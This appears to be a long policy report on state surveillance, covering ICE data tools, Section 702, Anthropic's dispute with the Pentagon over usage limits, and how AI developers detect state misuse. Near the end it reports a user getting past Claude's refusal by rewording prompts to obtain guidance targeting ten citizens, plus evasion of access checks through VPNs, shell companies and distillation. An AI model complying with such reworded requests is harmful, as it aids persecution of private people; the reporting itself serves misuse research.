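Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) now combines purchased data, government records, facial recognition and software for choosing whom to arrest. In 2025 it bought Webloc, a tool that maps the movements of phones from commercial location data, and agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for a platform called ImmigrationOS. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which displays possible deportation targets on a map and scores how likely each person is to be at a given address. Some of the addresses came from the department that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

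ICE officers also use Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a photograph of someone's face with about 200 million government images. According to documents obtained by 404 Media, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

Existing law supports much of what ICE does here. Federal law lets immigration officers question anyone they believe to be a foreigner about their right to be in the country. The Supreme Court wrote in 1973 that people can't expect their faces to be a mystery to the world, so photographing someone in public is probably not a search. Another statute requires other government agencies to give immigration officials information about the identity and location of foreigners on request. That statute was important in a suit that several states brought over sharing Medicaid records with ICE. A federal judge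 blocked the sharing in August 2025, then in December allowed ICE to receive addresses and other basic details but not medical information.

Critics argue that these laws were written when an officer could look up only one person at a time, and that patients gave Medicaid their addresses to get treatment. They also worry that if the app wrongly matches a citizen with a foreigner, the citizen may have to prove their status while detained.

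Spyware has a clearer legal limit. ICE needs a judge's warrant to hack a phone for evidence, and an administrative warrant signed by its own officials is not enough. But the Polish cases show why the wording of the warrant application matters. ICE's resumed contract with Paragon does not show whose phones it has hacked or what it told the judges.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Each year a special court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures, but not each target. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the agencies collect from hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and that the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results.

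When a foreign target and an American exchange messages, the agency obtains the American's messages too. The FBI can later search part of the stored data by an American's name or email address, also without a warrant. In 2023 the government released a court opinion that found FBI staff had improperly searched the data for people arrested at racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

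Officials defend these searches by pointing out that the government collected the data lawfully and that police don't normally need a warrant to look through their own files. They add that the FBI often searches for victims, such as companies that foreign hackers have broken into, and could not show probable cause that a victim had done anything wrong. Rules adopted after the abuses also helped reduce the searches. Official figures show that FBI searches about Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024. Opponents answer that rules are a weak protection if the FBI can relax them. A federal judge partly agreed, holding in a ruling released in January 2025 that such searches generally need a warrant, but she let prosecutors keep the evidence in that case.

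Congress came close to changing Section 702 in 2024, when a House amendment requiring warrants failed on a 212–212 tie. Lawmakers tried again this year. In April, *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) described how members of both parties blocked a longer renewal while they held out for a warrant requirement. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. That choice turned Democrats against renewal, according to *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (CBS News, 2026). A temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and Section 702 expired in June.

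Collection continued after the law lapsed because the court's annual approval remains valid, so companies must keep handing over data until 17 March 2027. According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), the leading Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees are trying to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes a renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to winning those reforms.

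This fight shows that a legislature can put pressure on a surveillance programme, because agencies that lose their legal authority have to bargain. It also shows how much that pressure depends on distrust of particular leaders. Meanwhile, other checks have weakened. In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the independent board that reviews such programmes, leaving it with too few members to issue official reports.

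### How AI changes the limits

Most of these laws control how a government obtains information, and leave it fairly free to analyse what it already holds. That freedom mattered less when people had to do the analysis. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of about 16 million, and still could not listen to everyone.

A rough calculation shows how AI changes this. Suppose a government records 20 minutes of speech a day from each of 10 million adults, or about 3.3 million hours in total. Listening to it all would take about 417,000 staff working eight hours a day. At $30,000 a year each, they would cost $12.5 billion a year. Now suppose software transcribes the speech for 4 cents an hour, and a cheap language model reads the transcripts for 10 cents per million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. Each person's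 20 minutes would come to about 4,000 tokens. Transcription would cost about $133,000 a day and reading about $4,000, or about $50 million a year together. These prices are assumptions, and they leave out collecting and storing the recordings, but a mid-sized country could pay even ten times as much.

Accuracy is a harder limit. If 1,000 of the 10 million people are dangerous, and the system finds 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. A police force that must justify each arrest would find such a list almost useless without much more work. A repressive user might not mind, because wrongly questioning 100,000 people also frightens them. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a model can't simply read from a transcript whether someone is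 dangerous or disloyal.

American agencies already hold tax, health and travel records and can buy location data, and a model could combine these into a profile of every resident without any recorded conversations. (Analysis of purchased data about Americans was one of the uses in dispute when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop restrictions on its models.) The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the sharing of records between agencies, but it has broad exceptions, including one for law enforcement. In the EU, data protection law generally requires a specific purpose for each use of personal data, and the AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but neither applies to purely national security work. By 2019 Feldstein had found AI surveillance technology in about half of advanced democracies, so a lack of equipment is not what limits government surveillance.

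AI could also weaken exposure, the check that worked best in Europe. A programme with thousands of analysts contains thousands of people who might object or talk to a journalist, as Microsoft engineers and Israeli intelligence sources did about Unit 8200. If a dozen people can run the same programme with AI, there will be far fewer potential sources. Better records might partly compensate. A government could require the software to log every query and give the logs to an independent inspector, who could use AI to check them all. This is technically possible, but the agencies would have to accept much closer supervision than most do now.

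### Remedies in democracies and autocracies

Greece and Egypt allow an unusually close comparison, because attackers in both countries used Predator against a leading opposition politician. Androulakis, the Greek target, still leads PASOK and has attended parliamentary hearings on the affair, and a Greek court has convicted the people who supplied the spyware. Ahmed Eltantawy, who tried to run for president of Egypt, went to prison in 2024 for circulating unauthorised election forms. His conviction was not formally about the spyware, and two cases are too few to generalise from. But no Egyptian court has tried anyone for hacking him, and Egypt's parliament has not forced an intelligence chief to explain it.

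In democracies, victims have usually been able to publish what happened, stay in politics and take the state to court without being jailed for it. Brejza now sits in the European Parliament. By contrast, the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor is in prison, and Bahraini victims had to sue in Britain. Several officials in democracies lost their jobs, and Polish voters replaced a government that had used Pegasus against the opposition, although the economy, abortion and much else also influenced that election.

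Democratic institutions were much less successful at preventing the surveillance or punishing those who ordered it. Greece's convictions are, according to Rijtano, the first of their kind in Europe, and they came almost five years after Predator infected Koukakis's phone. All four people convicted were involved in supplying the spyware. In Hungary and Spain, victims cannot get basic information about their own cases. Greek voters knew about the scandal when they re-elected the government, but an election decides many issues at once and does little for 87 people whose phones someone tried to hack.

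These remedies also depend on people finding out that they were targeted. Koukakis and Androulakis could seek justice because Predator left traces on their phones or in their messages. If an AI system selects someone from tax records and purchased location data, there is no infected phone for Citizen Lab to examine. Unless the law requires the government to notify that person, or an inspector to audit the system, nobody will know to bring a case, even if the courts would hear it.

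## When a developer refuses its own government

Even where the law lets a government analyse any data it holds, a developer can refuse to let the government use its model for that analysis. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon in 2026, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security in response. Two courts, applying different laws, have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon was entitled to make that declaration.

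### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed, relying mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon's version, Claude Gov, had looser rules than the public version. Anthropic allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without human control.

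Those two exclusions didn't trouble the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. (Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements that summer.)

The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI tools to military staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded contract drafts for three months. Meanwhile, in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

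Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government direct private industry. Together, the two threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and indispensable.

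Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that they were "very close".

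A supply chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier because someone might tamper with its products. The designation more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made two designations under two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) described in its appeal brief as separate authorities. Each sends disputes to a different court:

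| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | National security systems | Government information technology in general |
| Who might do the tampering | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Kinds of tampering | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
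| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin, in California, suspended the measures challenged in her court, but two weeks later the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. After these rulings, Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies.

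In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that it couldn't, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but Lin observed that many other software suppliers could do the same.

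She also found that the Pentagon should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. She reasoned that Section 3252 deals with covert sabotage, which does not describe a company openly insisting on a contract term. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Such evidence counts for more under the 2018 law because a supplier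 can be "any person" and need not be an adversary.

The wording of the statutes explains part of the judges' disagreement, but they read the Pentagon's motives differently too. Lin thought the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority thought it had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. The judges also differed on procedure. The 2018 law allows shortened procedures in urgent cases, and the majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

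Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed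 rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for this forecast, because appeals courts turn down most such requests.

For now, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude for military work, while Lin's ruling stops other agencies from carrying out Trump's order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

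### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main argument is about accountability. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and both must obey the laws Congress passes. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, so he argues that a supplier should not be able to forbid the armed forces from using AI in ways the law permits. The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar position, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

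The Pentagon says it doesn't intend to use AI for either of the excluded purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Accepting the exclusions might therefore have made little practical difference to it, but would have set a precedent for other suppliers. If every developer wrote its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to check which models they could use for each mission, and the lists might change whenever a company's management changed.

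Restrictions can also get in the way unintentionally. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A military unit facing an unexpected refusal might not have time to wait for a fix. Michael also says that Anthropic proposed in a December 2025 meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An officer who had to call for permission would depend on the supplier's judgement, even if Anthropic meant the proposal as flexibility.

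*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. AI makes the problem worse because even its developers can't fully predict what a model will do. Rao called it "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon can test a model in the situations its testers think of, but for everything else it has to place some trust in the developer.

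These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that it is free to do so. They are much weaker reasons for Hegseth's original order, which also told military suppliers to stop using Claude in unrelated work, such as a boot supplier's accounting.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions, but it objects to surveillance because the law hasn't kept up. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If the Pentagon promised only to use Claude lawfully, it could still have Claude sort through location data bought without a warrant.

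Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability. It had trained and tested Claude and didn't believe the model could do this work safely. Manufacturers routinely say what their products are unfit for, and an air force doesn't regard an aircraft's maximum load as a veto over its operations. The comparison works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but the company would still object even if a model sorted purchased location records very accurately.

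The company also rejects the charge that it wanted a veto. It had written its two limits into the contract in advance, and Amodei said it had never objected to a particular military operation. The government's best counterexample is that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking with another contractor, questioned how the military had used Claude in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use. He also offered several times to help the military switch to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

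Anthropic's strongest complaint is about the size of the penalty. A dissatisfied customer normally ends the contract, but the government told every agency and military contractor to drop the company. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one of its partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in civilian work for the Food and Drug Administration.

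The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because by then she had suspended most of the measures. The figures are Anthropic's own forecasts, and nobody knows what the full penalties would have done.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The company said it shared Anthropic's concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, yet it accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule. According to extracts OpenAI published the next day, the agreement required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment and existing surveillance statutes when handling private information, and barred it from using OpenAI's system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

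Critics quickly pointed out that this mostly repeated the law and didn't clearly rule out the analysis of purchased data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In early March OpenAI published a revised clause that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including deliberate tracking through commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

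The revision was an improvement because it dealt with the most obvious gap in the law. But words such as "intentional" and "deliberately" could still allow an agency to gather data on Americans while targeting foreigners, and OpenAI has not published the whole contract. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that the press later obtained. His opinion is not independent, since he was criticising a direct competitor that had just taken his company's place. OpenAI says it also relies on technical controls, because it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and involves staff with security clearances.

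xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work with less public discussion, according to press reports in February. Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms a year earlier. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The reported contract describes domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, as uses for which the system is not intended. It also denies Google any right to veto lawful operations.

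So the Pentagon was willing to sign contracts that mentioned both of Anthropic's concerns, as long as the supplier accepted lawful use as the rule. This gives some support to each account of the Pentagon's motives. It may have cared mainly about who has the final say, as the D.C. Circuit's majority believed. But OpenAI's revised clause on purchased data looks close to what Anthropic wanted, so it is harder to explain by the contract terms alone why Anthropic was treated so severely.

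Some employees disagreed with their companies. A group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

### Who should set the limits

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) supported Anthropic in court. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomes Lin's decision but argues that people's privacy should not depend on what a company chooses to allow. The EFF would rather have legal limits on surveillance that apply whichever supplier an agency uses.

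Companies can drop their limits on military use without asking the people those limits protected. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in 2024, Google dropped its own pledge the following year, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon during the negotiations. A legislature can repeal its rules too, but it has to vote in public, and its rules also cover agencies that build their own models or run open-weight ones.

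Hegseth's argument about accountability also supports legislation. He says elected officials should decide, but "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the executive wherever Congress has made no rule, as with the purchase of personal data without a warrant. A developer that refuses such a use isn't overruling the voters, because their representatives haven't yet decided the question.

That doesn't give developers a general right to make policy. A company could use the same freedom to withhold its model for much worse reasons, such as a political grudge or an owner's business interests. Lin protected Anthropic's public statements about its limits but, as Guariglia notes, left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech. Under both her ruling and the D.C. Circuit's, the Pentagon can lawfully stop buying from a company that refuses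 its terms.

### Refusal when rivals will sell

Nobody has shown that Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance. The Pentagon says it wasn't planning any, and it had other suppliers ready. Hegseth told Amodei so in February, before imposing any penalty.

The two exclusions would have been weak even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Lin describes them as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on military systems and couldn't see what officials asked Claude to do. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic knew less about how its product was used than Microsoft, which could at least see how much data Israel's Unit 8200 was storing.

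A refusal matters more when a developer is ahead of its competitors, because the state can replace a developer whose competitors are close behind. In April Anthropic revealed Mythos, a new model with unusual skill at cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it, only weeks after Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government evidently didn't regard other companies' models as equally good for every purpose. But the state also has more reason to compel a developer with no close competitor, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

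Anthropic may have had more influence on other companies' contracts than on its own. The dispute drew public attention to the purchase of personal data, and OpenAI tightened the clause in its own contract a few days later. If all four developers had insisted on the same two exclusions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, compel one of the companies or settle for an open-weight model. But each developer had reason to expect that another would take the contract.

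The penalty could make a joint refusal less likely. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Lawyers have advised contractors to consider whether to remove Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If other customers do remove them, a developer that refuses the Pentagon will lose business well beyond its military contract.

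Anthropic had protections that a developer in an autocracy would probably lack. It criticised the president's policy in public, sued his administration, won in one court and stayed in business. These protections helped the company survive its refusal, but they didn't oblige the Pentagon to accept the same limits from its next supplier.

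## What AI developers can control after release

Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude once the model was running on military systems. It knows much more about ordinary customers with hosted access, and it can choose who gets an account, examine their requests, block answers and cut customers off. But it may not recognize a foreign security agency that wants help with surveillance, because such agencies rarely sign up under their own names.

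### Who can get an account

Developers first screen users by location. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows access to its models from China. A developer can check a user's internet address, phone number or payment card, but these checks are easy to get around. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China and working in its government's interests, who reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country.

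A country list is also a crude way to predict conduct. It shuts out a Chinese dissident along with the police officer watching her, and lets in repressive officials from any country on the list. American AI companies do business openly in the United Arab Emirates, for example. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, links one operation with high confidence to Emirati officials. The operation mainly spread propaganda against the Muslim Brotherhood, but also compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists.

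In September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership test, because Chinese companies were reaching Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled through ownership from an unsupported country, wherever they operate. That includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such a country. If a Shanghai company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company that owns all of a German software firm, the German firm can't use Claude.

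Anthropic blocked sales of its AI to Chinese firms, arguing that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their managers want. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes this as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. An executive told the Financial Times that the block would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

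Anthropic's ownership rule uses a country to predict conduct, as Paragon did when it chose its customers. The rule would not have stopped S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T. The account holder was building a platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, population group and political leaning, probably for customers in the Gulf. Anthropic detected this from the account's activity. The rule also depends on knowing who owns a customer, which company registers often don't show.

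Identity checks could fill part of that gap. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June 2026 so that it could ask for a government-issued ID "in certain circumstances". On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its newest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

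A passport would have shown the person's nationality, but not their employer or what they planned to do. Asking for one could also deter dissidents, who have more reason than most people to avoid giving an American company a copy of their passport.

### Tiered access

Anthropic checks some customers more thoroughly before giving them its least restricted models. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announces the company's newest models, describes them as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone in a supported country can use it. Organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2 through one verification programme for security teams or another for life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

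This screens for both identity and use, but the uses it screens for are cyberattacks and biological weapons. An interior ministry does not need Mythos to rank dissidents. The filters on the general model have had similar priorities. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the first Fable release, they flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI and distillation (training a model to imitate another model's answers), but not surveillance.

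A filter to block surveillance would be harder to build. Such filters are small AI systems, called classifiers, that check each request and answer and block the ones that look dangerous. A request for code that breaks into a bank's server looks suspicious whoever sends it, but a request to read 25 social media posts and estimate each author's politics could come from a pollster, a sociologist or the secret police. To tell them apart, the developer would need to know who was asking or notice a pattern over many requests.

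### Monitoring and bans

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits surveillance and profiling without consent, including dossiers on activists, journalists and dissidents. The company enforces the policy partly by training Claude to refuse prohibited requests and partly by reviewing past use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its sources as detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. When investigators find a violation, they ban the accounts involved and use what they learn to look for similar users.

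How much the company can examine depends on what data it keeps. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, and that this carried "real costs" with customers. Anthropic applies the same default to Mythos models. But until it finishes software that reads and monitors requests inside the customer's own storage, some security customers can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic retains none of their data. Anthropic hopes the software will solve its version of the privacy problem Microsoft faced with Unit 8200.

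### What state-linked users asked for

In the surveillance cases OpenAI published in October 2025, users mostly wanted help writing documents. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan platforms such as X, Facebook and YouTube for political, ethnic and religious content. Another user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records and warn the authorities when certain people were traveling. Neither user asked ChatGPT to build the system or do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that any agency had used either tool.

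Other users in these cases wanted to identify critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the funders or the organisers. In a case from the June 2026 report, a user asked ChatGPT to design a system to automatically collect posts by "key persons" and send alerts about them. ChatGPT gave a general answer of about 500 words on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect it.

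Anthropic's cases are more serious because users got working systems. The company banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it linked with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and to build part of what was probably a government case-management system. The other, based in Qom, used Claude to develop a Firefox extension that harvested the identities of social network users, then deployed it.

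In Mali, a single consultant for the national security authorities used Claude to design software that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks and produce dossiers on people. The consultant did not use Claude to analyse the dossiers.

Chinese users relied on Claude more for analysis. According to Anthropic, one office that collects intelligence on religious groups had once needed many teams of analysts and was now producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Its dossiers covered Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians and members of Falun Gong, and the template had a place for leverage that officials could use against each person.

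Another user, who knew no Arabic, wanted to recruit informants who could report on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The user fed Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to find people with money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang, then had it draft approaches to them in Syrian dialect. Claude refused to help with covert interrogation or to create false identities on a large scale, but helped with most of the rest. Anthropic has only low confidence that this user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

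The clearest failure involved "stability maintenance", the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused to process a weekly stability maintenance report. The user, apparently a police academy student, tried different prompts and got guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", which included coercive questioning, close monitoring and stopping people from filing petitions. In a linked operation, a local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on overseas dissidents and asked it for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic acknowledges that in one of these operations Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

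A model can also refuse to help with a campaign without preventing it. In October 2025, someone connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that about two weeks later the same user asked for help polishing a status report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, though hardly anyone had engaged with them.

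The same user's other reports described operations to silence Chinese dissidents at home and abroad, with 300 staff in one province. They also mentioned experiments with AI models that the police could run on their own machines, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The police seem to have used ChatGPT mainly for editing. But because the user shared internal reports with it, OpenAI learned about a much larger programme, which the refused request alone could not have revealed.

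### What the reports leave uncounted

Neither company tries to count state surveillance on its platform. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, and OpenAI calls its October 2025 cases "a limited snapshot". They don't say how many accounts investigators examined, how many innocent users they banned or how long the average offender was active before being banned. Without those figures, nobody can estimate what share of state-linked users the companies catch.

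The reports also contain little about the people under surveillance. In its account of the "control" case, Anthropic doesn't say what happened to the ten citizens or whether anyone warned them. WhatsApp could warn the people targeted with Graphite, but an AI developer may have only a name in a prompt. Contacting a private citizen in China could also put that person in more danger.

Users often divide their work between several developers' models, so each company may see only a fragment of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company's investigators increasingly find this. Companies can partly compensate by sharing information. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account producing political propaganda in Kenya. Some of the evidence also consists of users' descriptions of their own work, which a contractor writing to a client has reasons to exaggerate.

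Most of the governments in these reports are authoritarian, and China appears most often. That could reflect who misuses the models or where investigators look. A police force in a democracy that buys access under a contract is less likely to look suspicious to investigators, even if it uses the model against journalists. Both companies also have an interest in the comparison with China, since OpenAI uses its reports to promote "democratic AI" and Anthropic campaigns for stronger export controls. Anthropic's descriptions of its own model's failures are more convincing because they don't help its case.

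Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) notes that none of the surveillance cases involved Fable or Mythos, and concludes that governments didn't need the strongest models. This is probably right for translating posts and filling in templates. But the surveillance cases date from January to July 2026, and Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was offline from 12 June to 1 July, so state-linked users had only about five weeks in which they could have been caught using it.

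### Resale and imitation

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that the ownership rule also covers customers who buy through the cloud companies. However, the cloud company may handle these customers' sign-up and payment. A shell company can also open an acceptable account and pass on requests from people whom the developer would reject. The developer then sees a customer in Singapore, for example, and may have to infer from the requests that the real user is a police bureau in another country.

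In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic said the purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* shows that the company was still reporting such efforts in September.

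Distillation doesn't give the imitator the original model's weights, so the copy is usually weaker. But the imitator can copy the most useful skills for much less than they cost to develop, and can leave out the refusals. Banning the accounts stops further copying, but the imitator keeps the answers already collected. Distillation was the only kind of misuse in Anthropic's September report that involved a Fable or Mythos model.

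### Open weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of these controls. It can write a licence and train the model to refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can train those refusals away.

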